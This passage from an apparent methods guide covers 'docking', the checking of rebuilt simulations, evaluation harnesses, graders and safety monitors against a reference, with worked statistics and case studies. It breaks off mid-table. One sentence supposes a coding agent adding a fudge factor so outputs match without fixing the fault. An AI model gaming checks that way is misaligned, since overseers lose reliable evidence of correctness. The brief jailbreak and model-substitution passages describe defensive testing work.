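| Tolerance, in SDs | Runs below which passing is very unlikely | Runs for an 80% chance of passing, with no true difference | Runs for an 80% chance of passing, with a true difference of half the tolerance |
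|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 69 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 135 | 430 | 1,240 |
| 0.1 | 540 | 1,710 | 4,950 |

*Approximate runs of each program, calculated from Knopov and Shvai's power formula. They advise against relying on it for fewer than five runs.*

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of runs needed. For the predator-prey programs, 430 runs in the denser setting would take under four hours with the fastest version GPT-4.1 wrote and more than four months with the slowest version Grok 3 wrote.

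Knopov and Shvai developed their method after one of their own comparisons was inconclusive. Knopov had trained an image model by two methods, twice each, and scored how well each version told familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the equivalence test did not show that the training methods were within 0.01 of each other. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that two runs per method had only about a 3 per cent chance of showing this, even if the methods were equally good. An 80 per cent chance would have taken about 12 runs.

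The figure of 12 is very uncertain because it relies on an SD estimated from only four runs. Its 95 per cent interval is 4 to 3,542 runs. In docking, the researcher can often avoid this problem by running the reference many times before the candidate exists. If that is impractical, Knopov and Shvai's experiments support planning with a cautiously high estimate of the SD.

Sometimes the reference can no longer be run and only its old results survive, which limits how much extra runs of the candidate can help. With 30 old results, even an unlimited number of new runs gives no more precision than 60 runs of each program. A difference test would then have 80 per cent power only for differences above about 0.51 SDs.

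Using the same random draws in both programs can reduce the number of runs needed, because the researcher can then compare the programs run by run, and variation that affects both equally cancels out. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, the number needed falls by about 90 per cent. For a tolerance of 0.2 SDs, that means about 43 pairs instead of 430 runs of each program.

### Choosing a tolerance

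Almost any candidate can pass if the tolerance is wide enough, so the researcher has to justify the choice. The best justification comes from the decision that depends on the output. For example, Knopov used a tolerance of 0.01 to compare a new training method with a simpler old one. An improvement below 0.01 would not have been worth the added complexity, and a loss of more than 0.01 would have ruled the new method out as a replacement. Knopov and Shvai acknowledge as a weakness that Knopov set the tolerance during the analysis instead of before the experiment.

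*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points to test whether eight top-scoring models are equivalent. The gap between these models and the next group was 30 to 48 points, so a difference of 5 points would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The study also gives results for tolerances of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the tolerance chosen.

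A developer can apply the same reasoning to an evaluation harness, although no study has tested it there. Suppose the developer would choose one model over another if it scored 4 points higher. If the candidate harness could be wrong by up to δ points in either direction for each model, it could shrink a true gap of 4 points to 4 − 2δ, so the tolerance δ must be below 2 points to keep the models in the right order. If the developer must hold back every model above a danger threshold, the tolerance should be no larger than the safety margin below that threshold.

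When docking a safety monitor, the tolerance should apply in both directions, because an unexpectedly high catch rate can be a sign of a bug, such as one that makes the monitor flag everything. A lower limit alone may be enough when deciding whether to use the monitor, since catching more harmful behaviour than the reference does is welcome.

A tolerance should be in the units of the output, such as percentage points, not in standard deviations (SDs). The number of runs depends on the SD, but the SD measures how noisy a program is, not how much an error matters. A tolerance of half an SD would allow larger errors in a noisier harness.

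Researchers should not derive the tolerance from the results either, because any candidate would pass at a large enough tolerance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, reports the smallest tolerances at which its comparisons would have passed, but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be. It calls one result inconclusive because the limit, 0.427 SDs, is too wide to show that the effect is negligible.

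### Equivalence tests on rebuilt simulations

Equivalence tests are still uncommon in docking, but Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) used them to check *Shachi*, a framework for building simulations with language-model agents from standard parts. They rebuilt eight published tasks in the framework and ran equivalence tests on three of them, with 30 samples from each version. They considered the tests too expensive to run on every task.

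The three tasks were number puzzles, an auction and a set of role-played conversations. Together they gave 13 comparisons, and Shachi passed them all. Four of these comparisons show how much passing depends on the tolerance.

| Measure | Original | Shachi | 90% interval for the difference | Tolerance | Tolerance in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit puzzles, share correct | 0.816 | 0.844 | 0.015 to 0.042 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
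| Auction, skill rating | 27.19 | 26.22 | −1.78 to −0.16 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Conversations, knowledge score | 5.959 | 5.956 | −0.181 to 0.176 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Conversations, social rules score | −0.035 | −0.030 | −0.009 to 0.020 | 0.20 | 6 |

*Results from Kuroki and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the SDs they report.*

On the two-digit puzzles, the whole interval is above zero, so an ordinary difference test would have rejected the match (p-value about 0.001). Shachi passed because the difference of 3 percentage points was within the tolerance of 5. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the results will be used, but Kuroki and colleagues say only that they based the tolerances on the characteristics of each measure.

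The tolerance for the social rules score is hard to defend. It would have included a version that averaged −0.20, almost six times as far from zero as the original's score. All seven conversation measures had the same tolerance of 0.20, even though some varied more than ten times as much as others. For the knowledge score, the tolerance was only half a standard deviation, so even a perfect copy had less than a one in five chance of passing with 30 samples. Shachi only just passed, with averages that happened to be almost identical.

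### Running until the estimate is precise

A researcher can also keep adding runs until the estimate is precise enough. *Statistical model checking* automates this. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) used a tool called MultiVeStA, which repeats a simulation until the confidence interval for a chosen measure is narrow enough. The tool only has to be able to restart the simulation with a new seed, advance it by one step and read off a value, so it could be used on a candidate and a reference written in different languages.

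One study used Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents from two groups move to another place on a grid if too few of their neighbours are similar to them. In the study's variant, one agent asked a language model which neighbours were similar, and the rest followed the usual rule. The tool MultiVeStA estimated the share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps, with 95 per cent intervals no more than 0.1 wide. Twenty runs of each version were enough for this precision. The runs took about two seconds for the original and almost two and a half hours for the variant.

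Blando and colleagues then compared the versions with t-tests, found no significant differences and concluded that the dynamics were the same, a mistake that Axtell and colleagues described. At this precision, the 90 per cent interval for the difference between the versions extends at most about 0.06 either side of the estimate. With a tolerance of 0.1, the versions would be equivalent at any step where their estimates were less than 0.04 apart. Even then, we would learn little about the language model, because it controlled only one of about 320 agents and could hardly affect the overall share.

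For docking, the researcher could keep adding runs until the 90 per cent interval for the difference extends no more than half the tolerance on either side of the estimate, and only then check whether the candidate passes. This takes about 21.6/*m*² runs of each program, where *m* is the tolerance in SDs, or 87 runs for a tolerance of half an SD. A candidate with no true difference then passes about 90 per cent of the time. The researcher also needs to set a minimum number of runs, because a few similar results at the start can make the interval too narrow. The researcher must not check for a pass after every batch and stop at the first one, because each check gives an unfaithful candidate another chance to pass by luck.

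## Tracing a mismatch to the code, the specification or the reference

A failed comparison shows that two programs differ, but not which one is wrong. The blog Un peu de math describes a rerun of Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament, in which strategies competed in a game of cooperation and betrayal. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won Axelrod's tournament but came eighth in the rerun. The post lists several possible reasons. The original paper describes some strategies too loosely to reproduce, and its source code is not available. Axelrod may also have made an error or played too few repetitions, and the new code may have bugs.

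A mismatch in docking can likewise come from the candidate, the specification, the reference or the comparison itself. It helps to look for the cause in a fixed order:

1. Check that neither chance nor a mistake in the comparison explains the difference.
2. Find the first component whose output differs.
3. List the rules in that component that the two authors could have read differently, and switch them one at a time.
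4. Go back to the specification to decide which version is right.

The cases below are all simulations, so using this procedure on a harness or a safety monitor is an inference from them.

### Two new programs against a published result

In 2001 Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod published a model of how cooperation can arise among strangers. Each of its 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. In every generation, each agent gets a few chances, called pairings, to help a randomly chosen agent. The first agent helps if the two tags differ by no more than its own tolerance. The donor then loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1. After the pairings, the program compares each agent's score with that of another random agent, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's tag and tolerance, with occasional mutations.

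*Replication, Replication and Replication* (Edmonds and Hales, 2003) describes two reimplementations of this model that agreed closely with each other but not with the published results.

| Pairings | Published | First reimplementation | Second reimplementation | Reimplementation with a different rule for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
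| 4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| 6 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| 8 | 79.2 | 79.2 | – | 79.2 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 79.4 | – | 79.4 |

*Percentage of pairings in which the agent helped, from Edmonds and Hales.*

At two pairings, both new programs gave 42.6%, so chance cannot explain the gap of 38 percentage points. A programming error is also unlikely, because both programmers would have had to make the same one. The remaining possible source was the description, which gives the offspring to the agent with the higher score but has no rule for equal scores.

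Edmonds and Hales tried three rules for ties. Their programs had picked one of the two agents at random. When they instead let the agent whose turn it was win every tie, the rate at two pairings fell to 4.4 per cent. The change also fixed the other large discrepancies, which had appeared when the cost of helping was high. At a cost of 0.5, the published rate was 24.7 per cent, compared with 45.9 per cent under random tie-breaking and 26.2 per cent under the new rule. The original program therefore almost certainly had a tie rule that its description left out.

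This small rule matters because ties are common when few agents help each other. If the current agent always wins ties, each agent in a tied population leaves exactly one offspring. If a coin toss decides, some agents leave two offspring by luck, and these share a tag and can start helping each other. Another experiment supports this explanation. Edmonds and Hales set every tolerance to zero, so that agents helped only those with identical tags. At two pairings, agents helped in 65.4 per cent of cases when ties were broken at random, and in none when the current agent always won.

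A researcher who had tested the programs only at three pairings, the model's standard setting, would have got results of 73.6 and 73.7 and accepted the match. The programs differed most where cooperation was only just possible. Docking should therefore include settings close to the point where a program's behaviour changes sharply.

Edmonds and Hales also changed a comparison unrelated to the mismatch, so that agents helped only if the difference between tags was strictly less than their tolerance, rather than less than or equal to it. Helping disappeared at every setting. An agent with zero tolerance must help its exact copies under the original rule but can refuse under the strict one. Nearly all the help in the model went to exact copies. When Edmonds and Hales added slight noise to inherited tags, the rate of helping at three pairings fell from 73.7 to 4.0 per cent.

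Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod concluded that helping others with sufficiently similar tags can establish cooperation. Edmonds and Hales narrowed this to agents that must help those with identical tags and can copy themselves exactly. The reference followed its description in this respect, but Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Chance and faulty comparisons

A statistical test can give false alarms far more often than its significance level suggests. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues guarded against this when they rebuilt the 2016 model of a stock market split across two exchanges. For most settings they had only the published averages, each from 50,000 runs. Before using a test on those averages, they repeatedly tried it on two sets of results from their own program that differed only in random seeds.

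A t-test at the 5 per cent level that treated one average as an exact target rejected the match in 17 to 49 per cent of these trials, depending on the setting. That average came from a finite number of runs, and ignoring its sampling error is enough to raise the false alarm rate from 5 to about 17 per cent. When Ratliff-Crain and colleagues switched to a bootstrap, false alarms fell to between 5 and 8 per cent. Anyone with a working reference can do the same check by splitting its runs into two groups and docking one against the other.

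A mismatch can also come from the code that extracts the results. Wilensky and Rand rebuilt a model by Axelrod and Ross Hammond in which agents of four colours decide whether to cooperate with their own colour and with others. A student of Axelrod's compared the two programs and found significant differences in two of three measures. But the student had misread the names of some variables in the new program. For example, the student took "cc-count", the number of altruistic agents, to be the number of times two agents cooperated.

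Correcting the counts made the mismatch slightly worse, but the correction was right because the earlier figures measured different quantities. Someone who kept only changes that brought the results closer would have undone it.

### Finding the first component that differs

In a large program, a wrong final result could come from almost anywhere. *Leveraging Modularity During Replication of High-Fidelity Models* (Vermeer, Hjorth and colleagues, 2020) describes rebuilding EpiModel, a detailed simulation of HIV transmission, in NetLogo. The team compared the two versions one part at a time, starting with the smallest parts.

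One of these calculates viral load, the amount of virus in an infected person's blood. The calculation involves no chance, so the researchers required identical numbers from both programs, but the numbers differed. According to the documentation, viral load changes linearly during each stage of an infection. EpiModel applied this to the logarithm of the viral load, while the new program applied it to the viral load itself. Halfway through a change from 1,000 to 10 million copies of the virus, EpiModel's method gives 100,000 and the new program's gives about 5 million. This difference alone made HIV about 10 per cent more common in the new simulation, but nobody could have identified the cause from that final figure.

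Parts that involve chance need a different test. Vermeer and colleagues copied the state of EpiModel, including every person and relationship, into their own program. They ran both programs for a single step, 100,000 times each, and compared the numbers of new infections. Starting from the same state let them set aside how relationships form, which they had deliberately programmed differently.

The one-step test exposed several faults. The script that copied the state had swapped two attributes and mistranslated a stage of infection that EpiModel's developers had renamed. The programs also combined the risks of two exposures differently, a calculation the researchers had thought too trivial to check separately.

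After these corrections, they repeated the test from 50 starting states. Ten still showed a significant difference, when two or three would be expected by chance. The cause was an average contact rate of 0.955 in EpiModel's code, which was rounded to 0.96 in the documentation. Once both programs used the same value, only two of the 50 comparisons differed. Comparing a single component can therefore reveal very small errors. An error this small might well be within the tolerance for the whole program, in which case it doesn't need to be traced.

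### Switching disputed rules

Once the search has narrowed to a component, the researcher can change one rule at a time, ideally predicting the effect of each change before testing it, as Wilensky and Rand did for one of their changes.

Rand and Wilensky first suspected a difference in the timing of decisions. In the original, agents decided one after another whether to help each neighbour, while in the new program each pair decided simultaneously. Rand changed the rule and the results stayed the same, so this difference hadn't caused the mismatch. He and Wilensky then proved that the two methods always give the same totals.

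The next possible cause was the order of events. In the new program, agents reproduced and died before they interacted, whereas in the original they interacted first. New arrivals therefore had no chance to benefit from cooperation before they reproduced. Wilensky and Rand expected this to cause fewer births, a smaller population and more variable results. Experiments confirmed the smaller population, and correcting the order reduced the variation, but not enough.

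Hammond then noticed that the new program let agents reproduce in the same order at every step, so some of them always had first claim on empty space. The original shuffled the list of agents each time.

| Version | Cooperative actions | Ethnocentric agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| New program, as first compared | 79.7% | 69.1% |
| After correcting the counts | 80.0% | 67.8% |
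| After also correcting the order of events and the shuffling | 76.8% | 74.7% |

*Averages over ten runs, from Wilensky and Rand.*

The share of cooperative actions still differed significantly at the end. Wilensky and Rand accepted this because the original paper's main claim was about ethnocentrism.

Changing one rule at a time can fail if the mismatch has two causes that interact. Radax and Rengs (2009), in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore tried every combination of rule changes. They were rebuilding a 1998 model by Joshua Epstein, in which agents with fixed strategies move around a grid, play against their neighbours, and reproduce or die depending on their winnings. Epstein did not reply when they tried to contact him, so they worked from his written description.

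They turned seven doubtful points into yes-or-no switches. These included whether a dead agent leaves the grid at once or at the end of the step, whether newborns start at a random age, and whether a newborn's starting resources come out of its parent's. They also tested some points that the description does settle. Epstein had written that each agent completes all its actions before the next one starts, and one switch changed this so that all agents move, then all play, then all reproduce. Seven switches give 2⁷ = 128 versions, and running each version 30 times in each of two of Epstein's settings took 7,680 runs.

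In the first setting, where agents do not die of old age, only one version was statistically indistinguishable from the original, but it used the all-at-once schedule, which contradicts Epstein's description. The 64 versions that used the schedule he described averaged at most 759 cooperators, compared with Epstein's 779. In the second setting, where agents live for at most 100 steps, seven versions matched. All seven used the described schedule, but six gave newborns a random age, which makes little sense. No version matched in both settings. Radax and Rengs concluded that Epstein had left some assumption unstated or had used slightly different programs for the two settings.

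In the experiment, the schedule changed the results in every comparison, while the choice of random number generator had no detectable effect. The age assigned to newborns should make no difference if nobody dies of old age, and in that setting only 3 of 64 comparisons were significant, about as many as expected by chance. With a maximum age, 54 of 64 were significant. Testing a rule whose effect is known in advance is a good way to check that the switches work.

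The main drawback is that each additional switch doubles the number of versions. Downes and colleagues found about 25 open decisions per paper on average in the papers they reviewed, which would give more than 33 million combinations. Testing all combinations is therefore practical only for a few rules, after the researcher has found the component where the programs diverge.

The most important disputed rule in the stock market model, which the original paper describes in two sentences, lets a trader accept a price already on offer when that price is good enough. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues assumed that a trader looks at the prices on both exchanges and trades at the quoted price. In code that the original authors released later, the trader checks only its own exchange and bids the full amount the share is worth to it. This can be costly, because the order may end up at the other exchange,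 where the expected price is no longer available.

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues put the second rule into their own program and changed nothing else. In one setting with delayed information, the traders' total gains went from 19 per cent above the published figure to 2 per cent below it. The new result still failed the statistical test, so at least one other difference probably remains. The rule also affects the model's main conclusions. The original paper found that splitting the market had mixed effects, but under the first reading, splitting it made trades faster in every experiment and left traders better off in most.

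### Deciding what to change

If the specification is clear on a point and the candidate departs from it, the candidate needs correcting. Both of Wilensky and Rand's late changes were of this kind. Axelrod and Hammond's written description puts interaction before reproduction and has agents reproduce in random order, so the changes would have been right even if they had not improved the match.

When both programs fit the wording, the specification needs amending. Its owner should choose the reading that suits the program's purpose, even if it differs from the reference's. In the HIV simulation, the new program's version of viral load was closer to the medical data than EpiModel's. Vermeer and colleagues still adopted EpiModel's version so that they could compare the two programs, and noted the point as a possible improvement. For a grader or safety monitor, copying the reference in this way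 could preserve a poor choice. After any amendment, both authors should repeat the whole comparison, since the change may have broken something that used to match.

The reference is at fault if it contradicts a clear specification. A single identified error is a reason to repair the reference and run the comparison again, but the reference should be retired if the reasons for trusting it no longer hold. For example, in the simplest setting, with a single exchange, the market code that the original authors released gave gains for traders 11 to 18 per cent above those published in 2016, although it reproduced seven of eight results from a later paper. It also has an apparent bug. One function requires every order's size to be positive and then treats any positive size as a purchase, so it may send sales to the wrong exchange. Adding this bug to the new program did not bring it closer to the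 published results in most settings, so the bug is probably not the main cause of the discrepancy. Until someone finds the cause, a match with this code would be poor evidence that a candidate implements the 2016 model.

A second new implementation can help show that the reference is the odd one out. Edmonds and Hales say their double replication let them criticise the original "with confidence". Their confidence was justified because they went on to find the missing rule. Agreement between the two replications would not have been enough on its own, given the risk of a common-mode failure. Reviewers should settle a mismatch by checking the specification, even if most of the implementations differ from it.

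### Keeping fresh settings for the final test

A developer can get almost any candidate to match by changing it repeatedly and stopping at the first version that passes. If 128 wrong versions each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, about six will pass. A match found this way is much weaker evidence than one from a version chosen in advance.

Radax and Rengs's experiment shows how testing a second setting can help. Seven versions appeared successful in the setting with a maximum age, but the other setting ruled out all seven.

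Adjusting a number is riskier than switching a rule, because a number can take many more values. EpiModel's developers multiplied all contact rates by 1.324 so the simulation would produce a realistic level of HIV. Modellers often calibrate this way, but afterwards the level of HIV can no longer serve as a test of the model. A coding agent told to remove a mismatch could add a similar factor to a candidate, making the outputs agree without fixing the fault. Every change should therefore have a reason in the specification, and the developer should record that reason before seeing the new results.

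Even after well-justified changes, the final comparison should use settings that weren't used to find those changes. Wilensky and Rand compared their final version with the same published results that had guided their corrections, so the match is weaker evidence than it would have been on new settings. If the reference still runs, the developer can use it to produce new results. If only old results survive, the developer should set some aside before looking for the fault. For example, someone repeating Edmonds and Hales's work could use the results for different numbers of pairings to find the tie rule and save those for different costs. At a cost of 0.6, the published rate was 2.2 per cent. Random tie-breaking gives 8.1 per cent and the corrected rule gives 2.1 per cent, so the correction would pass a test on results that weren't used to find it.

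## Docking evaluation harnesses, graders and safety monitors

An evaluation harness is in one way easier to dock than a simulation, because most of its randomness comes from the AI model it tests. A developer can save the model's responses and give them to both harnesses. Any difference in the scores must then come from the code.

Docking is a form of verification, so it does not show whether a harness's questions are any good. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a *benchmark*, which supplies the tasks, correct answers and scoring metrics, from the harness that runs it. It treats faults in the two as separate problems.

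### What the levels of equivalence mean for a harness

Axtell and colleagues devised their three levels for simulations, so applying them to harnesses is an inference.

| Level | What two harnesses must share |
|---|---|
| Numerical identity | The same verdict on every recorded response |
| Distributional equivalence | The same distribution of scores over fresh runs of the model |
| Relational equivalence | The same ranking of models |

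Comparing verdicts on recorded responses is the strictest test of scoring code, but it doesn't test anything that happens before a response arrives. A harness that cuts the model off mid-answer could still pass. Running the model afresh tests the whole harness, but the model's randomness makes the comparison less precise.

Two harnesses can even rank the same models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, first with each benchmark's own evaluation code and then with a common harness that kept the questions and answers but standardised choices such as prompt format and answer parsing. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On one 100-question benchmark, the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.47), so models that did well under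 one harness tended to do badly under the other.

### Comparing one stage at a time

Apart from the model call, a harness mostly consists of ordinary code that should give the same output whenever it gets the same input. A developer can therefore compare two harnesses in stages:

1. Give both harnesses the same tasks and capture each request before it goes to the model. The prompts should be identical, and so should settings such as the temperature (how random the model's choices are), the length limit and any text that ends the response early.
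2. Send the requests once and save the raw responses.
3. Have both harnesses parse the same responses and compare the answers they extract.
4. Have both harnesses score the same extracted answers and compare the verdicts.
5. Have both harnesses combine the same verdicts and compare the final scores.

Small differences at any of these stages can have large effects. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured several of them on 1,319 school mathematics problems, and Berriche and colleagues found others in published benchmarks.

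| Stage | Difference | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Length limit of 8 tokens (word fragments) instead of 1,024 | 0.08% instead of 93.18% (Verma) |
| Request | Response ends at the first line break | Costs one model 85.9 points (Berriche and colleagues) |
| Parsing | Three rules for finding the answer in the same responses | 54.59%, 87.87% or 90.37% (Verma) |
| Final score | Unreadable answers left out of the total | 100% instead of 0.2% (Berriche and colleagues) |

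In the last case, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. None of these settings made the harness crash. In another benchmark, the length limit was below the minimum GPT-5.4's provider allowed, so every request failed. The harness searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by chance and reported a score of 0.3 per cent. With a valid limit, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 per cent.

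The recorded responses should come from several models, including some that often ignore formatting instructions. When Berriche and colleagues compared ways of extracting answers, the median effect among the affected models was 1.3 points, but the largest was 79.7. A developer who docked two harnesses using a single model that reliably follows formatting instructions would probably have missed the problem. Verma found a similar pattern with two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions. One reads the letter the model writes, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. The gap between them was 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model.

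Published code is not always a safe reference. The paper for one of the cybersecurity benchmarks specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released script in effect always picks the most likely next token. For one model, this difference changed the score by 40 points and changed whether 274 of 500 answers were marked correct. A candidate that faithfully followed the paper would therefore fail to match the script. Across the eight benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone, so an AI writing these harnesses from their descriptions would have had to guess many of the settings.

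Some graders also call a language model to judge each response. The developer can check that the two graders' prompts match exactly, then give both graders the same saved judgements. If the judge's verdicts vary between calls, the developer should also run the reference grader twice on every response. If its two runs agree on 95 per cent of responses, then 95 per cent is a realistic target for the new grader, because even a perfect copy would agree with the reference only about that often.

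### A harness with 500 tasks

Suppose a model passes about 60 per cent of 500 tasks, and each harness collects and scores its own responses. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in pass rates extends

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.061

or 6.1 percentage points, on either side of the observed difference. A scoring bug that cost the model 3 points would usually go unnoticed.

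Now suppose both harnesses score the same 500 recorded responses and disagree on 20 of them (4 per cent). The reference alone passes ten of these, and the candidate alone passes the other ten. The interval shrinks to

1.96 × √(0.04 / 500) = 0.0175

or about 1.8 points. To get the same precision from separate runs, the developer would need about 6,000 tasks.

The gain comes from the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. *KPHarness* (2026), a paper on software for game-playing AI agents, gives the general formula for the variance of a paired difference:

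Var(*D*) = Var(candidate) + Var(reference) − 2 Cov(candidate, reference)

In this example, each harness's verdicts have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The covariance is 0.22, because a response that passes in one harness nearly always passes in the other. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.44 = 0.04, compared with 0.48 for separate runs.

The 1.8-point interval estimates how far the scores could differ on other tasks of the same kind. On these 500 responses the difference is exactly zero, since both harnesses give a score of 60 per cent, but their verdicts differ on 20 responses. Someone should read all 20, which takes little time, and trace each disagreement to a rule in the code.

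Fresh runs are still necessary, because the harnesses may handle retries, timeouts or tools differently. Running both on the same tasks helps here too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the software that gives a coding model its tools and instructions. The study found that replacing this software changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of 45 difficult programming tasks, and that rerunning the same software changed 13 per cent too. If outcomes on 500 tasks were equally unstable, the interval for one fresh run of each evaluation harness would extend about 3.2 points either way.

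Liu and Han recommend reporting a rerun next to every such comparison. For docking, this means running the reference twice and counting how many outcomes change. If the candidate disagrees with the reference about as often as the reference disagrees with itself, the disagreements may just be noise. Checking whether the same disagreements recur also helps. In Liu and Han's experiment, the tasks that only one particular setup passed differed from run to run, whereas a scoring bug would tend to affect the same tasks every time.

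### Checking that both harnesses reach the same model

Comparing fresh runs requires both harnesses to call the same model, but a company serving a model over the internet may replace it with a compressed version or another model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample problem, much like docking. The tester collects responses to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from one distribution. The test resembles the energy test but averages the similarity between texts instead of the distance between numbers.

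These tests have serious limits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that, for smaller models, the probability of detecting a substitution stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, the test's false alarm rate. Two services can also produce noticeably different text from the same model because they run it with different software. When Verma changed only the software component that computes attention, the text changed for 39 to 55 per cent of prompts.

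*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that tries to avoid detection by sending only some requests to a substitute model. A developer docking two harnesses rarely needs to detect this. Alternating the two harnesses' requests to the same service over the same period is usually enough, because any change in the model then affects both.

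### Parity checks on ported benchmarks

Some developers already dock evaluation harnesses, although they call it a *parity check*. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ported more than 80 benchmarks to a shared harness called Harbor. Contributors could use coding agents to write the code, with a tutorial and instructions made for that purpose. Shi and colleagues do not report how much of the code AI wrote, so their results do not give a failure rate for AI-written harnesses.

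A typical parity check compared the average scores of the same agent and model on the original benchmark and on the port, normally over three runs of each. The port passed if the two averages agreed within a margin consistent with their standard errors. This is a difference test, so noisier scores make it easier to pass. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 90 per cent interval for the difference after three runs each extends about 2.6 points either way, so the check could not show that a port was within 2 points of the original.

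Other developers had already ported several of the benchmarks to a system called Terminal-Bench. For these, the team compared the original with the Terminal-Bench port, and that port with Harbor's. Small errors can add up across the two comparisons. If the scores in each comparison agree to within 2 points, the original and Harbor's version could still be 4 points apart.

The check was better for SWT-Bench, which tests whether agents can write tests that reproduce bugs. The original benchmark had no code for running an agent, so the team ran the original scoring program on Harbor's outputs. This compares Harbor's scoring with the original's on the same responses, as in the 500-task example.

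The team also ran each benchmark's *oracle solutions*, the answers its creators supply as correct, and expected all of them to pass. This exposed many faults in the original benchmarks, which comparing a port with its original would have missed if the port reproduced them. The scoring script for a data-science benchmark needed 11 corrections before the benchmark's own correct outputs received full marks. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, 15 supplied solutions were invalid and nine tasks timed out.

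Both kinds of check missed one fault in the port of GAIA2, which tests agents in simulated apps where events such as incoming messages occur during a task. All 800 oracle solutions passed, and the team compared the port with the original on 100 tasks. Human reviewers later looked at four tasks that the strongest models had mostly failed. In all four, the port never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. The parity check may have missed this because it used the benchmark's own agent, while the main evaluation connected other agents through a different interface. A developer should therefore dock the setup that people will use, and inspect the tasks that every model fails.

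Harbor also includes a safety benchmark, StrongReject, which tests whether models answer forbidden requests when someone adds a *jailbreak*, a trick meant to get around their safeguards. For the parity check, the team used 150 of the 12,207 combinations of requests and jailbreaks, covering three of the 39 jailbreak methods. Only a safe refusal earns full marks, so the oracle check showed that the grader rewards refusals, but not that it penalises harmful answers. In the main evaluation, models averaged 0.92 out of 1. If scores in the parity check were similarly high, most of the responses compared were refusals, and the comparison provided little evidence about how the two graders treat harm.

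If the original harness is unavailable, developers sometimes compare their scores with published ones. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reports 18 such comparisons for a rebuilt harness. The median difference was about two points, which the paper takes as support for the harness, but two comparisons on programming tasks were off by roughly 13 points. One model had a published score of 57.9 per cent and scored 44.5 on the rebuilt harness. The paper attributes this to the original scripts generating or processing answers differently. This may be correct, but a fault in the harness that affected only some programming tasks would barely change the median. If the developers had had the original responses, they could have rescored them to check whether their scoring code was responsible.

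Some harnesses differ from the reference on purpose. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) says the models' developers wrote their own harness because the parsers in open-source ones may miss correct answers in unexpected formats. A harness like this should fail an exact comparison with an open-source one, so it is more useful to check whether every disagreement comes from the intended change.

### AI-written training environments

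In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns by acting in a program called an environment, which responds to each action and gives rewards. Calculating a reward is much like grading a response, so environments closely resemble evaluation code.

Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had a coding agent write fast versions of five environments: a Game Boy emulator, a Pokémon battle simulator, a physics simulation of a running robot, a card game and the video game Pong. They tested individual components, then combinations of components, and then whole episodes. In the whole-episode tests, they ran 100 episodes in the old and new versions with the same random seeds and actions, and compared every step. Four environments had to match exactly, and the physics simulation had to match within 0.001.

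Testing components separately made a large difference. When the agent could see only the results of whole episodes in the physics simulation, it failed to produce a correct version in 42 attempts. It could not work out, for example, that one force had the wrong sign. When it also had component tests, it needed five attempts. In the Pokémon simulator, component tests caught 68 per cent of the bugs, tests of combinations caught 24 per cent and whole battles caught 8 per cent. These results support comparing a harness with its reference stage by stage before comparing final scores.

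As in vjeux's Pokémon port, 100 matching episodes don't rule out differences. Up to 3 per cent of episodes could still contain one (at 95 per cent confidence).

Karten and colleagues also trained a player in each version, ran each player in both and used equivalence tests to compare the results. They report that all five environments passed, but their figures for the robot do not support this. The player trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the original. The 107-point difference exceeds their tolerance of 100, so an equivalence test on these averages could not have passed.

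### Safety monitors and rare positives

Harmful behaviour is usually rare, which makes overall agreement a poor measure for docking a safety monitor. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful and a perfect reference flags exactly those ten. All three of these candidates agree with it 99 per cent of the time:

| Candidate | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Agreement |
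|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |
| Misses half | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 99% |
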